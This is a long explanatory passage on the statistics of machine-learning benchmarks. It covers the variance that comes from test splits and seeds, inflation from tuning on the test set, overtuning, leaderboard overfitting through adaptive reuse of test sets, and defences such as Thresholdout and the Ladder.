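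Error bars based on seeds can therefore be far too narrow. Every run faces the same test images, so a hard test set lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect the differences between them. Suppose a network has 95% population accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the standard error is 0.22 points, and its runs share 45% of the variance, like those of the small neural network. Averaging a hundred runs shrinks the run-specific part of the error to about 0.016 points, but the shared part is still about 0.15 points, nine times as large. A researcher who looks only at the spread between runs might conclude that the average is accurate to a few hundredths of a point. Averaging over seeds is still worthwhile because it evens out real differences in quality between networks, but it can't show how the result depends on the split.

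Eve and colleagues also tested image and language networks on real data. Using twenty splits instead of one helped as much as making the test set up to about eleven times larger. It also helped to rank methods. With 240 training images of lymph-node tissue, the network MobileNetV2 was on average 0.9 points more accurate than DenseNet121 at detecting cancer. A single split ranked the two networks correctly in 46% of trials, and twenty splits did so in 82%.

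These datasets were small, with 60 test images per split in the lymph-node example, and the case for resampling is strongest on small datasets. With 10,000 test images, resampling reduces the error by the same proportion, but the error is already much smaller. Whether the reduction is worthwhile depends on how close the competing methods are in performance.

Averaging over splits can also change which method looks better. When Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 restaurant and shop reviews, XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on most splits. But it sometimes learned almost nothing, and these failures brought its average below BERT's. Someone who can train several times and discard a failed run may reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa. A single split would probably have shown its usual lead but not the failures.

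### SINS-10, a dataset with ten splits

Random splits of one dataset overlap. An image in the test set of one split is usually in the training set of another, so the scores are not independent and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. Statisticians have a correction for this, but it makes real differences harder to detect. Eve and colleagues applied it to fourteen comparisons of image networks in which one network was better. In nine of them, the corrected test had not detected the difference after twenty splits.

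In *MaxGain*, Gouk, Pfahringer and colleagues (2018) avoided the overlap by building a new dataset, SINS-10. It contains 100,000 colour photographs from ImageNet, each 96 pixels square, in ten equally large classes. According to the dataset's page at the University of Waikato, they divided it into ten separate blocks of 10,000 images, with the first 9,000 of each block for training and the last 1,000 for testing. A researcher trains and tests two methods on each block, which gives ten pairs of scores. No two pairs share an image, so a paired t-test can show whether the average difference between the methods is larger than chance would produce.

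The ten blocks are fixed and public, like any standard split, so results stay comparable between papers. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 points for one block's test score and about 0.4 points for the average over all ten, the same as for a single test set of 10,000 images. The t-test also estimates how much the result varies with the training images, which isn't possible with a single split.

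In return, each network trains on 9,000 images instead of 90,000. A method that wins with 9,000 may lose with ten times as many, just as MobileNetV2 overtook DenseNet121 only when there were enough training images. Because the photographs come from ImageNet, a network pretrained on ImageNet may also have been trained on some of the test images.

### What redrawing costs

Twenty splits require at least twenty training runs, and more if each split has its own hyperparameter search. Gorman and Bedrick needed a large computing grid to retrain just one of their taggers, Flair, and thought many researchers lacked the resources to do the same. Repeated splitting is impractical for a network that takes weeks to train. It is easier for researchers who already train ten or twenty networks with different seeds, since they could change the split along with the seed without adding any training runs.

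Results on a new split also can't be compared directly with published ones, such as those on the MNIST list. A researcher would have to retrain the older models on the new split, which isn't always possible. The three taggers that no longer ran have published scores on the standard split, but nobody can easily get new scores for them. Reshuffling MNIST digit by digit would also put digits from the same writer in both the training and test sets, which its makers had avoided.

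Redrawing splits also gives researchers choices that a standard split rules out. They can decide how many splits to draw and which seed to use, and can stop when the average looks good. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, notes that two researchers with the same data but different random splits may disagree about whether a result is significant. He proposes averaging over many splits and provides a measure of whether there are enough for a second researcher to reach the same conclusion. He also shows that the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow for comparing two models, as most benchmark papers do.

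A published list of splits, drawn before anyone trains a model, removes most of this freedom. SINS-10 has such a list, and the owners of other datasets could publish twenty splits as easily as one. For an existing dataset, it takes the least work to keep the standard split for comparison with earlier work and redraw only for the few methods whose scores are close. The new splits would still reuse the old images, so if researchers settled on a design because it did well on the CIFAR-10 test images, the design will keep part of its advantage.

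## Reporting the best of many models scored on one test set

A researcher can gain an advantage on the CIFAR-10 test images without designing anything to suit them, just by reporting the best of many test scores, as the student with thirty seeds did. Researchers also do this when they choose hyperparameters, seeds or saved versions of a network by their test scores and then report those same scores, a practice known as test-tuning.

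### Why the best score is too high

Take two equally good models with test scores a and b. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. Over many possible test sets, the average of the scores matches the models' shared population accuracy. The gap is never negative and is zero only when the scores are equal, so the higher score is too high on average. If the sampling errors follow a bell curve with standard error σ and the models make their mistakes independently, the average excess is 0.56σ. For two models with 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, that is 0.12 percentage points.

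With k models, the best score lies roughly at the level that a single score has a one-in-k chance of exceeding. The chance that a score exceeds the population accuracy by more than z standard errors falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 1/k and taking logarithms gives z²/2 = ln k, so z = √(2 ln k) and

expected inflation ≈ σ √(2 ln k)

The approximation is always too high, because the true chance is smaller than e^(−z²/2). For two models it is more than double the exact value, and it improves slowly as k grows. The table compares it with the exact average for equally good, independent models at 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, where σ is 0.22 points.

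| Models scored | Approximate inflation | Exact inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Reporting the best of ten models inflates the score by a third of a point, and going from 100 models to 10,000 adds less than that.

Real models are not independent or equally good, and both facts make the inflation smaller. Networks trained on the same images share part of their sampling error, and the shared part doesn't affect which one scores highest. If it makes up a proportion ρ of the variance, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.45, as it was for the small neural network in the experiment with frozen and resampled splits, the inflation for thirty models falls from 0.45 to 0.33 points.

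When some models are better than others, the winner often wins on merit. Suppose the models' population accuracies follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. The best score is then further above the average, but only a proportion σ²/(σ² + τ²) of its lead is due to luck. For thirty independent models, the inflation is 0.31 points if τ equals σ, and 0.20 points if τ is twice σ.

### Searching for a lucky seed

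Models that differ only in their random seed are close to equally good. If the hundred networks Fleuret trained on MNIST had been equally good and independent, the best should have beaten the average by about 0.25 percentage points. It beat the median by 0.18 points, which is plausible for networks that share many of their mistakes. Fleuret ranks seed selection as the worst in a list of ways to cheat.

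In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) searched on a much larger scale. (The title is the line of code that sets the seed to 3407 in PyTorch.) He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, which took 30 seconds per seed and about 83 hours in total on one graphics processor. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed gave 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a difference of 1.82 points with the same design and hyperparameters. If the scores followed a bell curve with this standard deviation, the best of 10,000 would be expected to be 0.89 points above the average. Picard's best was 0.81 points above.

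Picard calls these scores validation accuracy, but CIFAR-10 has no validation set, so he presumably used the 10,000 test images. At 90% accuracy, a score on that many images has a standard error of 0.30 points, which is more than the spread between his seeds. Models trained from different seeds must therefore share at least about 40% of the sampling error, and possibly more, since some of the spread may come from real differences in quality.

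When Picard doubled the training time and used 500 seeds, the average rose to 90.70%, but the standard deviation hardly changed, at 0.20 points. He infers from the stable spread that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. His experiment can't show this, because he scored every network on the same images, and a network that happened to suit them would keep its lead however long the training lasted.

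On ImageNet, Picard tried 50 seeds on each of three pretrained networks, and the best seed beat the worst by 0.37 to 0.46 points. He thinks this underestimates the usual variation, because all 50 runs of a network started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer. Even so, he notes that researchers widely regard a gain of half a point as significant and may use it to argue for publication.

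Researchers can benefit from a lucky seed without deliberately searching for one. When a researcher changes a hyperparameter or rewrites part of a network, the new training run also makes new random choices. If the change is useless, the researcher has in effect tried another seed, and may keep the change because the score went up. Picard suspects that competing groups do the same collectively, since the big computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and reviewers favour high scores. He believes many published results are overstated for this reason, though his experiment measures only how large the overstatement could be.

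*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) recommends optimising the seed like any other hyperparameter, which seems to contradict Fleuret. The two views are compatible if the researcher picks the seed on a validation set and then scores the chosen network once on the test set. Bethard also reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found that more than half used seeds in risky ways. The risky uses were fixing a single seed so that others could replicate the result and varying only the seed when comparing models, neither of which involves choosing a seed by its test score.

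### Test-tuning in published code

The code and papers of well-known projects give better evidence of test-tuning, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists several examples. PyTorch's official example program for ImageNet scores the network on the validation images after every pass through the training data, and keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best score. This is test-tuning, because most papers report accuracy on these same images. The programs for three image networks, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, print the validation score under the name "test".

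Something similar happens in language processing. The test labels for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, are withheld, so researchers often report scores on its public validation set. The language model BERT's developers searched exhaustively for the hyperparameters that did best on this set. For the smaller tasks, they also trained the model several times from different random starts and kept the best run. RoBERTa is a later version of BERT, and its developers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported accuracy on the same data.

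The bias is milder in BERT because it affects only the development-set scores. The main GLUE results were scored on withheld test labels, so choosing among random restarts on the development set was legitimate tuning for those results.

These projects are influential, and many researchers start from their code. But we can't infer from a list of examples what proportion of papers test-tune. Fregonara and colleagues suspect that researchers accept the practice because training is expensive and because they assume that test-tuned models can be compared fairly with one another. They set out to check this assumption.

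### The same networks tuned both ways

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. Two were CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, which replaces the digit images with short one-dimensional signals. The other three were GLUE tasks: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). They compared eight networks on each benchmark. The networks ranged from simple ones with about a thousand parameters on MNIST-1D to pretrained language models with over a hundred million.

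For every network, they repeated the following procedure thirty times:

1. Pool the labelled examples and draw a training set from the pool at random with replacement. This leaves out about 37% of the examples. Use half of these for validation and half for testing.
2. Draw thirty hyperparameter configurations at random, each with its own seed, and train one model with each.
3. Score all thirty models on both the validation set and the test set.
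4. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compare the two on the test set.

Both picks come from the same thirty models, so their test scores differ only because of which set was used for tuning. On average, this difference is a fair measure of the inflation caused by tuning on the test set. The validation and test sets are random halves of the same leftover examples, so they are equally useful for identifying good models. The two picks should therefore have the same population accuracy on average, and only the test-tuned pick has an inflated test score.

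For each benchmark, the table gives the lowest and highest average inflation among the eight networks, in percentage points. The fourth column, calculated from the benchmark's average accuracy, shows what the inflation would have been if the thirty models had been equally good and independent. The last column is the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test accuracy over the thirty repetitions.

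| Benchmark | Test examples | Measured inflation | If equally good and independent | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 1.8 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 2.7 | 1.21 to 1.41 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3.7 | 1.76 to 2.54 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 4.2 | 1.75 to 2.73 |

The measured inflation, averaged over the eight networks, was between a quarter and a half of the calculated figure. Real differences in quality between models explain part of the gap. For example, a bad learning rate can ruin a network, which then scores poorly on both sets. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the two selected models had the same test score, almost always because they were the same model. The scores matched in only 13% of the MRPC runs.

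The inflation depends heavily on the number of test examples. It averaged about 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on RTE, whose test sets were less than a twentieth of the size. The largest inflation, 2.81 points, was for DistilBERT on RTE. This model was right only 59% of the time on a task with two possible answers, so its configurations may have differed little in quality, and chance may have played a larger part in which one scored best.

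Fregonara and colleagues estimated how much each hyperparameter contributed to the inflation from test-tuning. The learning rate accounted for 24% to 32% and the seed for 16% to 28%, so most of the inflation did not come from picking lucky seeds. Test-tuning also inflated scores far less than training directly on the test examples, which produced scores of nearly 100% on every benchmark. It closed at most a tenth of the gap between the score without test-tuning and that ceiling.

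Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation small because it was below the run-to-run variation for 35 of the 40 combinations of network and benchmark. This comparison slightly understates the importance of the inflation. Run-to-run variation is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, so it shrinks when researchers average several runs. Averaging doesn't remove the inflation if the researcher test-tunes each run, because inflation always raises the score. The variation in the table also includes the effect of redrawing the split. Part of that effect cancels when researchers compare two models on a standard split, so an inflation of 0.1 points is larger relative to the variation that remains.

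### Test-tuning one model or all of them

Whether test-tuning changes a ranking depends on which networks are tuned that way. Fregonara and colleagues first compared each network's test-tuned score with the validation-tuned scores of its seven rivals. With scores averaged over the thirty runs, 18 of the 40 networks overtook at least one rival. On RTE, BERT rose from fifth place to third. On CIFAR-10, where the gaps between networks were larger relative to the inflation from test-tuning, only one of the eight gained a place. It was a VGG network, which passed a ResNet that had been 0.03 points ahead.

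They then test-tuned all eight networks. The average scores rose by similar amounts, and the rankings on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE stayed the same. On each of MRPC and CoLA, two adjacent networks that had been at most 0.3 points apart swapped places. The best network remained the best on all five benchmarks.

These rankings rest on averages of thirty runs, and most papers report far fewer. In a single run, test-tuning every network reversed the order of between 1 and 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs, depending on the benchmark. Repeating the experiment on a new split, with honest tuning both times, reversed between 2.5 and 7.2 pairs. When two close models are compared on one split, the choice of split is therefore more likely to reverse their order than test-tuning is, provided that both models were test-tuned to the same extent.

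That condition is demanding. Every network in this experiment had thirty configurations, but in a typical paper, the researchers try many versions of their own method and may copy the settings of its rivals from earlier work, as the developers of MCRec did. If independent models all have a true accuracy of 95%, picking the best of 100 on a test set of 10,000 images inflates the reported accuracy by 0.21 percentage points more, on average, than picking the best of 10. The results of two papers that both disclose tuning on the test set can therefore still not be comparable, unless the papers also report how many models were tried.

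Fregonara and colleagues also tested their chosen CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs collected later by repeating the procedure that produced CIFAR-10. The validation-tuned networks averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned networks 86.12%. The advantage of test-tuning had disappeared, as expected if it was only luck. On CIFAR-10, then, test-tuning exaggerated the score but did not lead to a poorer choice of network. Choosing networks by their CIFAR-10.1 scores gave 86.55%, a gain of about 0.4 points. One would expect a larger gain from a smaller test set.

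The experiment's main limitation is that it used only random search. Fregonara and colleagues drew all the configurations without looking at any scores, which is why the formula for the best of k models applies. A search that learns from earlier test scores could inflate the best score more. They say they haven't seen such methods used for test-tuning in practice, which is surprising, because adjusting the settings by hand after seeing each score is an obvious way to develop a network.

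Thirty configurations is also a modest number. One additional test on MNIST-1D used 100 configurations and 10,000 test examples, and the inflation was still small compared with the run-to-run variation, but that test involved only one network. All five benchmarks were classification tasks, and none was as large as ImageNet. The searches did not cover changes to a network's design, which researchers also judge by test scores.

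### A test-tuned model on drug-discovery leaderboards

A public leaderboard resembles the comparison in which only one model is test-tuned, because anyone who test-tunes a model competes with people who may not have. Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, tried test-tuning on the 22 Therapeutics Data Commons leaderboards for predicting how the body handles a drug. One leaderboard covers whether a drug can enter the brain, and another whether it damages the liver. Each has a fixed split with public test labels.

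Koleiev and colleagues used boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, instead of neural networks. They chose the chemical features and hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training molecules for the honest version, and tuned them on the test molecules for the other. The table shows how many leaderboards each version did well on, using the best of three tuning stages.

| Final position | Honest tuning | Test-tuning |
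|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 0 | 2 |
| Lower | 20 | 12 |

On the liver-damage leaderboard, test-tuning moved the model from sixteenth place to second. Its score rose from 0.86 to 0.94, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. On the leaderboard for how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, the model ranked twenty-first with or without test-tuning. On a few leaderboards, the score was slightly worse with test-tuning than without it.

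These jumps look much more serious than the changes on CIFAR-10, for several reasons. Some of the drug datasets contain only a few hundred molecules, and only a fifth of those are in the test set. The leading models often have similar scores, so a small gain can move a model up many places. Koleiev and colleagues also chose features and hyperparameters with search methods that use earlier scores. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

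Test-tuning can also happen by accident. Koleiev and colleagues examined the code of two real entries, GradientBoost and XGBoost, by the same developer. Before tuning, the code called a function that split the whole dataset again at random, so some of the official test molecules ended up in the validation set. The developer may well have believed the tuning was honest. When Koleiev and colleagues corrected the mistake, GradientBoost fell from first place to third on its leaderboard and XGBoost from second to eighth.

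Several members of the team work for Receptor.AI, whose own models were among those compared, so they have a stake in how the other entries are judged. But they don't claim that test-tuning explains the leaderboards as a whole. An entry called MapLight was in the top three on 17 of the 22 leaderboards, more than their test-tuned model was, and it used the same chemical features for every task. A model tuned to one test set would be unlikely to do well on so many others.

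### When selection also produces a worse model

Before deep learning was popular, research on small medical datasets had shown how large selection bias could become. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated studies that try to recognise a disease from the activity of 6,000 genes. Each dataset had only 40 samples, 20 from each of two groups. The genes did not differ between the groups, so no classifier could do better than chance, an error rate of 50%.

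They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error, as some researchers had done in their papers. One kind appeared to have an error below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets, and the other on 38%. On new samples, both were no better than guessing. With 40 samples and a true error of 50%, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so a search over many settings can easily find one that scores well below 50% by chance.

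Varma and Simon's remedy was nested cross-validation. The researcher sets aside part of the data, repeats the whole tuning process on the rest, scores the chosen classifier on the part set aside, and then does the same with other parts. This removed most of the bias. A separate test set serves the same purpose when there is enough data.

In those simulations, every setting was equally useless, so tuning could not make the classifiers worse. Cawley and Talbot showed in 2010 that tuning for too long can harm a model that works. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and adjusted a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce its cross-validation error. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the tuning began to fit chance patterns in the sample. In their experiments, the harm was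 often about as large as the difference in performance between learning algorithms.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens in practice. They reanalysed seven large collections of hyperparameter searches that recorded both validation and test scores. At each point in a search, the current pick is the setting with the best validation score so far. The search overtunes if it replaces a pick with another that is worse on new data. To compare different tasks, they divided the loss by the most that the search had gained:

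relative overtuning = (error of current pick − lowest error of any pick) / (error of first setting − lowest error of any pick)

Suppose we measure each setting's error on test data that the search didn't use. The first setting has an error of 10%, and the search then finds one with 8%. It finally chooses a setting that looks better on the validation set but has a test error of 9%. The relative overtuning is (9 − 8)/(10 − 8) = 0.5, so the search lost half of its gain. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first setting tried.

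About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and about 10% had a ratio above 1. These figures leave out searches that never improved much on the first setting, for which the ratio would be unstable. Three of the seven collections showed almost no overtuning, but in two others it affected more than half of the searches.

In the collection that Schneider and colleagues studied most closely, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by nearly half, and replacing a single validation set with repeated cross-validation cut them by more than a third. Longer searches overtuned more often, though the effect levelled off. Search methods that use earlier scores to choose the next setting overtuned slightly more often than random search, but lost less when they did.

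## Learning from repeated test scores, and ways to limit it

Fregonara and colleagues drew all thirty configurations of a network before looking at any scores. Researchers usually train a network, look at its test score, change something and train again, and they get ideas from papers whose authors did the same. This is adaptive reuse of a test set, in which earlier scores influence which models come next. It can inflate a score far more than picking the best of many independent models does.

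### Why the usual guarantee fails

Suppose a researcher settles on k models before anyone draws the n test images. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits the chance that any of the k test scores is further than ε from the population accuracy:

probability of an error above ε ≤ 2k e^(−2ε²n)

The factor k appears because the bound adds up each model's chance of an error larger than ε. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)). With 10,000 test images, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. It grows slowly with the number of models because k is inside a logarithm.

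The inequality holds only for models that don't depend on the test images. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that choosing a second model after seeing the first one's test score already breaks this condition.

A guarantee has to cover every model the researcher could have trained, not only the ones actually trained, because different test images would have produced different scores and led the researcher to train other models. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) calls this the "garden of forking paths", a name taken from the statisticians Gelman and Loken. If the researcher reacts only to whether each score is good or bad, there are 2^k possible sequences of good and bad scores after k scores, and each may lead to a different next model. So 2^k replaces k in the formula, and ε grows to roughly √(k ln 2 / (2n)). For 1,000 scores on 10,000 images, that is about 19 points.

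Such a bound is only a ceiling on the damage. But a very simple procedure gets more than halfway there.

### Scoring 60% on coin flips

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competition leaderboards that requires no training and no look at the test images. Take a test set of 10,000 images in two classes, and suppose that the labels are coin flips, so that no model can have a population accuracy other than 50%. The attacker does the following:

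1. Submit 1,000 labellings, each of which gives every image one of the two labels at random.
2. Keep each labelling that scores above 50%.
3. Reverse all the labels in each labelling that scores below 50%, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%.
4. Give each image the label that it has in most of the 1,000 resulting labellings, and submit this vote.

Blum and Hardt throw the below-chance labellings away instead of reversing them. That also works, but it wastes half of the submissions.

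A random labelling gets 5,000 images right on average, with a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2 = 50. Its average distance from 5,000 is 50 × √(2/π) ≈ 40 images. After step 3, every labelling gets at least 5,000 images right, so the average rises to about 5,040, or 50.4%.

That lead is tiny, but 1,000 independent labellings have it. On any one image, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000 / 2 ≈ 15.8. The vote gets the image right if more than 500 votes are correct. Since 504 is a quarter of a standard deviation above 500, this happens about 60% of the time. In general,

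test accuracy of the vote ≈ Φ(√(2k / (πn))) ≈ 1/2 + √(k/n) / π

where Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a bell curve lies less than z standard deviations above the mean. Without the reversed labellings, the vote would score about 57%.

On new images, the vote is right half of the time. The attacker has learned only whether each labelling matches more or less than half of these 10,000 labels, and the labels of other images are independent coin flips, so all ten points above 50% are inflation. The standard error at 50% accuracy is half a point, which puts the vote's score twenty standard errors above its population accuracy. Reporting the best of the 1,000 random labellings would have given only about 51.6%.

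Only the last of the 1,001 submissions depends on earlier scores, so the attack needs just one adaptive step. Rounding the published scores is a weak defence, because the attacker only needs to know which side of 50% each labelling falls on. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, strengthen the attack by weighting each labelling's vote by its score. They also find that the attack works less well when there are many classes.

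Researchers developing an image classifier keep the changes that raised a test score, drop those that lowered it, and combine what they have kept. This has the same structure as submitting random guesses and combining the ones that scored well, although nobody develops a classifier by guessing at random.

### How many test examples reuse requires

The formula for the vote implies that, for k submissions, limiting the inflation to τ takes about k/(π²τ²) test images. For 1,000 submissions and an inflation of one percentage point, this is about a million images. If the researcher had fixed the 1,000 models in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee, with 95% probability, that about 53,000 images put every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. With 10,000 submissions, the vote requires about ten million images, while models fixed in advance require only about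 64,000.

In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues treat data reuse generally by counting the questions an analyst asks. The answer to a question can be any average over the population, such as a model's accuracy. The table shows how the number of test examples needed to answer k questions to a fixed accuracy grows with k.

| Kind of questions | Answers | Test examples needed |
|---|---|---|
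| Fixed in advance | Exact test scores | Order log k |
| Adaptive | Exact test scores | Order k |
| Adaptive | A fresh test set for each question | Order k |
| Adaptive | Best general methods | Order √k |

When the number of questions k rises from 100 to 10,000, log k doubles, √k grows tenfold and k grows a hundredfold. So in the worst case, reusing one test set and publishing exact scores saves no data compared with collecting a new test set for every question.

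The best general methods add random noise to each answer. Dwork and colleagues took the idea from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. A procedure is differentially private if changing one example barely changes the probability of any output. They proved that a model chosen using such outputs can't fit the test set much better than it fits the population.

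If the organisers add noise with a standard deviation of two points to each of the attacker's 1,000 scores, the vote scores about 52.4% instead of 60%. A random labelling usually scores within about half a point of 50%, so the noise often leads the attacker to keep a labelling that should have been reversed. The drawback is that honest participants also get scores that are typically two points off.

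No method can do fundamentally better than √k for arbitrary adaptive questions about arbitrary data. Dwork and colleagues have an algorithm that answers far more questions when the data have a limited number of attributes, but its running time grows exponentially with that number, which rules it out for images. Improving on √k in practice requires answering fewer or easier questions.

### Thresholdout

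Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a program called Thresholdout that consults the test set sparingly. The researcher has full access to the training set but can reach the test set only through the program. Whoever runs it supplies both sets, a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. When the researcher asks for the accuracy of a model, Thresholdout does the following:

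1. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the model's accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
3. If the two differ by less than T, give or take some random noise, return the training accuracy.
4. Otherwise, return the test accuracy plus random noise, and reduce the budget by one.

When an answer comes from step 3, the researcher learns only that the two accuracies are close, which reveals very little about the test set. An answer from step 4 reveals more, and the budget limits how often step 4 can occur.

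Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the population value until the training scores have been clearly misleading for B of the questions. The number of test examples needed grows with the logarithm of the total number of questions and, apart from small factors, with the square root of B. A researcher can therefore ask a very large number of questions, as long as few of them are about models that overfit the training set.

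Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a random binary label. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes correlated with the label, kept those whose correlation agreed between the training and test sets, and let the 500 with the strongest training correlations vote on the label. This is a common way to build a classifier, and much closer to real practice than submitting random labellings. With ordinary access to the test set, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training and test sets, but 50% on fresh data. With Thresholdout and a threshold of four points, the analyst got a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, though it could be off by up to four points. When twenty of the attributes were given a weak real connection to the label, the analyst still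 found a good classifier.

The noise in this experiment was smaller than the proof requires. The constants in the proof are impractical. The theorem requires about 69 million test examples to keep 1,000 answers within five points of the truth with 95% probability, while allowing for ten misleading training scores. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these values to be applied directly.

Deep learning poses a further problem for Thresholdout because large networks often fit their training images almost perfectly. A network with 100% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy has a gap of five points. If the threshold is four points, every question about such a network uses up one unit of the budget, and Thresholdout amounts to adding noise to every test score. The proof still holds if another estimate replaces the training accuracy, so a researcher could instead use the accuracy on a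 separate validation set, which should usually be close to the test accuracy.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission. It needs one for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt used this to design the Ladder, which takes a set of hidden test labels and a step size η. For each new submission, it does the following:

1. Compute the submission's error rate on the test set.
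2. If this is lower than the current record by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new record.
3. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

A participant whose model falls short learns nothing except that it did not clearly beat the record.

The proof counts possible histories, as in the garden of forking paths. An error rate can't fall below zero, so the record can improve by η at most about 1/η times, however many submissions there are. A list of the rounds in which the record changed, with the new values, captures everything a participant has learned. This list takes about (1/η) log(k/η) bits instead of k, so there are far fewer possible histories, and Hoeffding's inequality can bound the error for all of them at once. A smaller step η makes the record more precise but allows more histories. The best compromise is a step of about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which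 gives the published record an error of the same order.

For a fixed accuracy, the number of test examples needed therefore grows only with log k, as it would if the participants had chosen their models in advance. However, the guarantee is coarse, since for 10,000 test examples n^(−1/3) is 4.6 percentage points, even without the logarithm and the constants. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate to n^(−0.4), or 2.5 points, by adding randomness. It also showed that any further improvement would mean progress on the general problem of adaptive questions, on which researchers have been stuck for years. Neither guarantee is precise enough to rank two CIFAR-10 networks half a point apart.

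Blum and Hardt therefore also give a version that sets its own step size. It compares the new submission with the record holder example by example, and publishes a new record if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference. Suppose that on 200 of 10,000 images, exactly one of the two networks is right. The standard error of the difference is then about 14 images, so the new network has to classify over 14 more images correctly than the old one. This rule is much more useful, but it has no proof. A one-standard-error lead is weak evidence, the rule does not adjust for the number of comparisons, and the new submission may depend on the test set.

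They tested this version with the majority-vote attack on 4,000 coin-flip labels. With ordinary scores, the vote's published error fell far below 50% as the number of submissions grew. Against the Ladder, they changed the attack to use only the labellings that had set a record, because the others give the attacker no information. The published error then stayed within the range expected for the best of many random labellings. Records soon become rare, so the attacker has too little information to exploit. Among 1,000 random labellings in random order, only seven or eight would be expected to beat all earlier ones, even with no minimum step.

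Blum and Hardt also reran a real competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Only a few neighbours in the top ten changed places, and most of the score differences there were not statistically significant.

The Ladder keeps a separate record for each team, which makes it vulnerable to participants with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

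The proof is for two-class tasks, but it carries over to other competitions. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one record for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that extra accounts bring no advantage.

Both Thresholdout and the Ladder work only if participants can't compute test scores themselves, so they can't protect MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose test labels are already public. The Ladder would also hinder researchers who want to measure how much accuracy a network loses when they remove one of its parts, because the reduced network rarely beats the previous best score.

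### Submission limits and private test sets

Competition organisers mostly rely on simpler measures. Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, limits how often participants can submit and splits the hidden test labels into two parts. In the photo competition, 3,600 labels determined the public leaderboard, which participants could see throughout, and 8,400 determined the final ranking.

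Limiting submissions reduces the number of test scores a team can learn from. ImageNet's limit of two a week allows 104 a year. If its 100,000 test labels were coin flips between two classes, a majority vote over a year's submissions would gain about one percentage point. But a limit for each participant doesn't limit the total. If a hundred teams publish their methods and scores and learn from one another, they can learn from a hundred times as many scores as one team could alone.

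The private part protects the final ranking because its scores stay hidden until the competition ends. Participants can still overfit the public part. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the vote scored far better than chance on the 4,000 public labels but was right half of the time on the 8,000 private ones. In real competitions, the public and private rankings usually agree much better, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred competitions.

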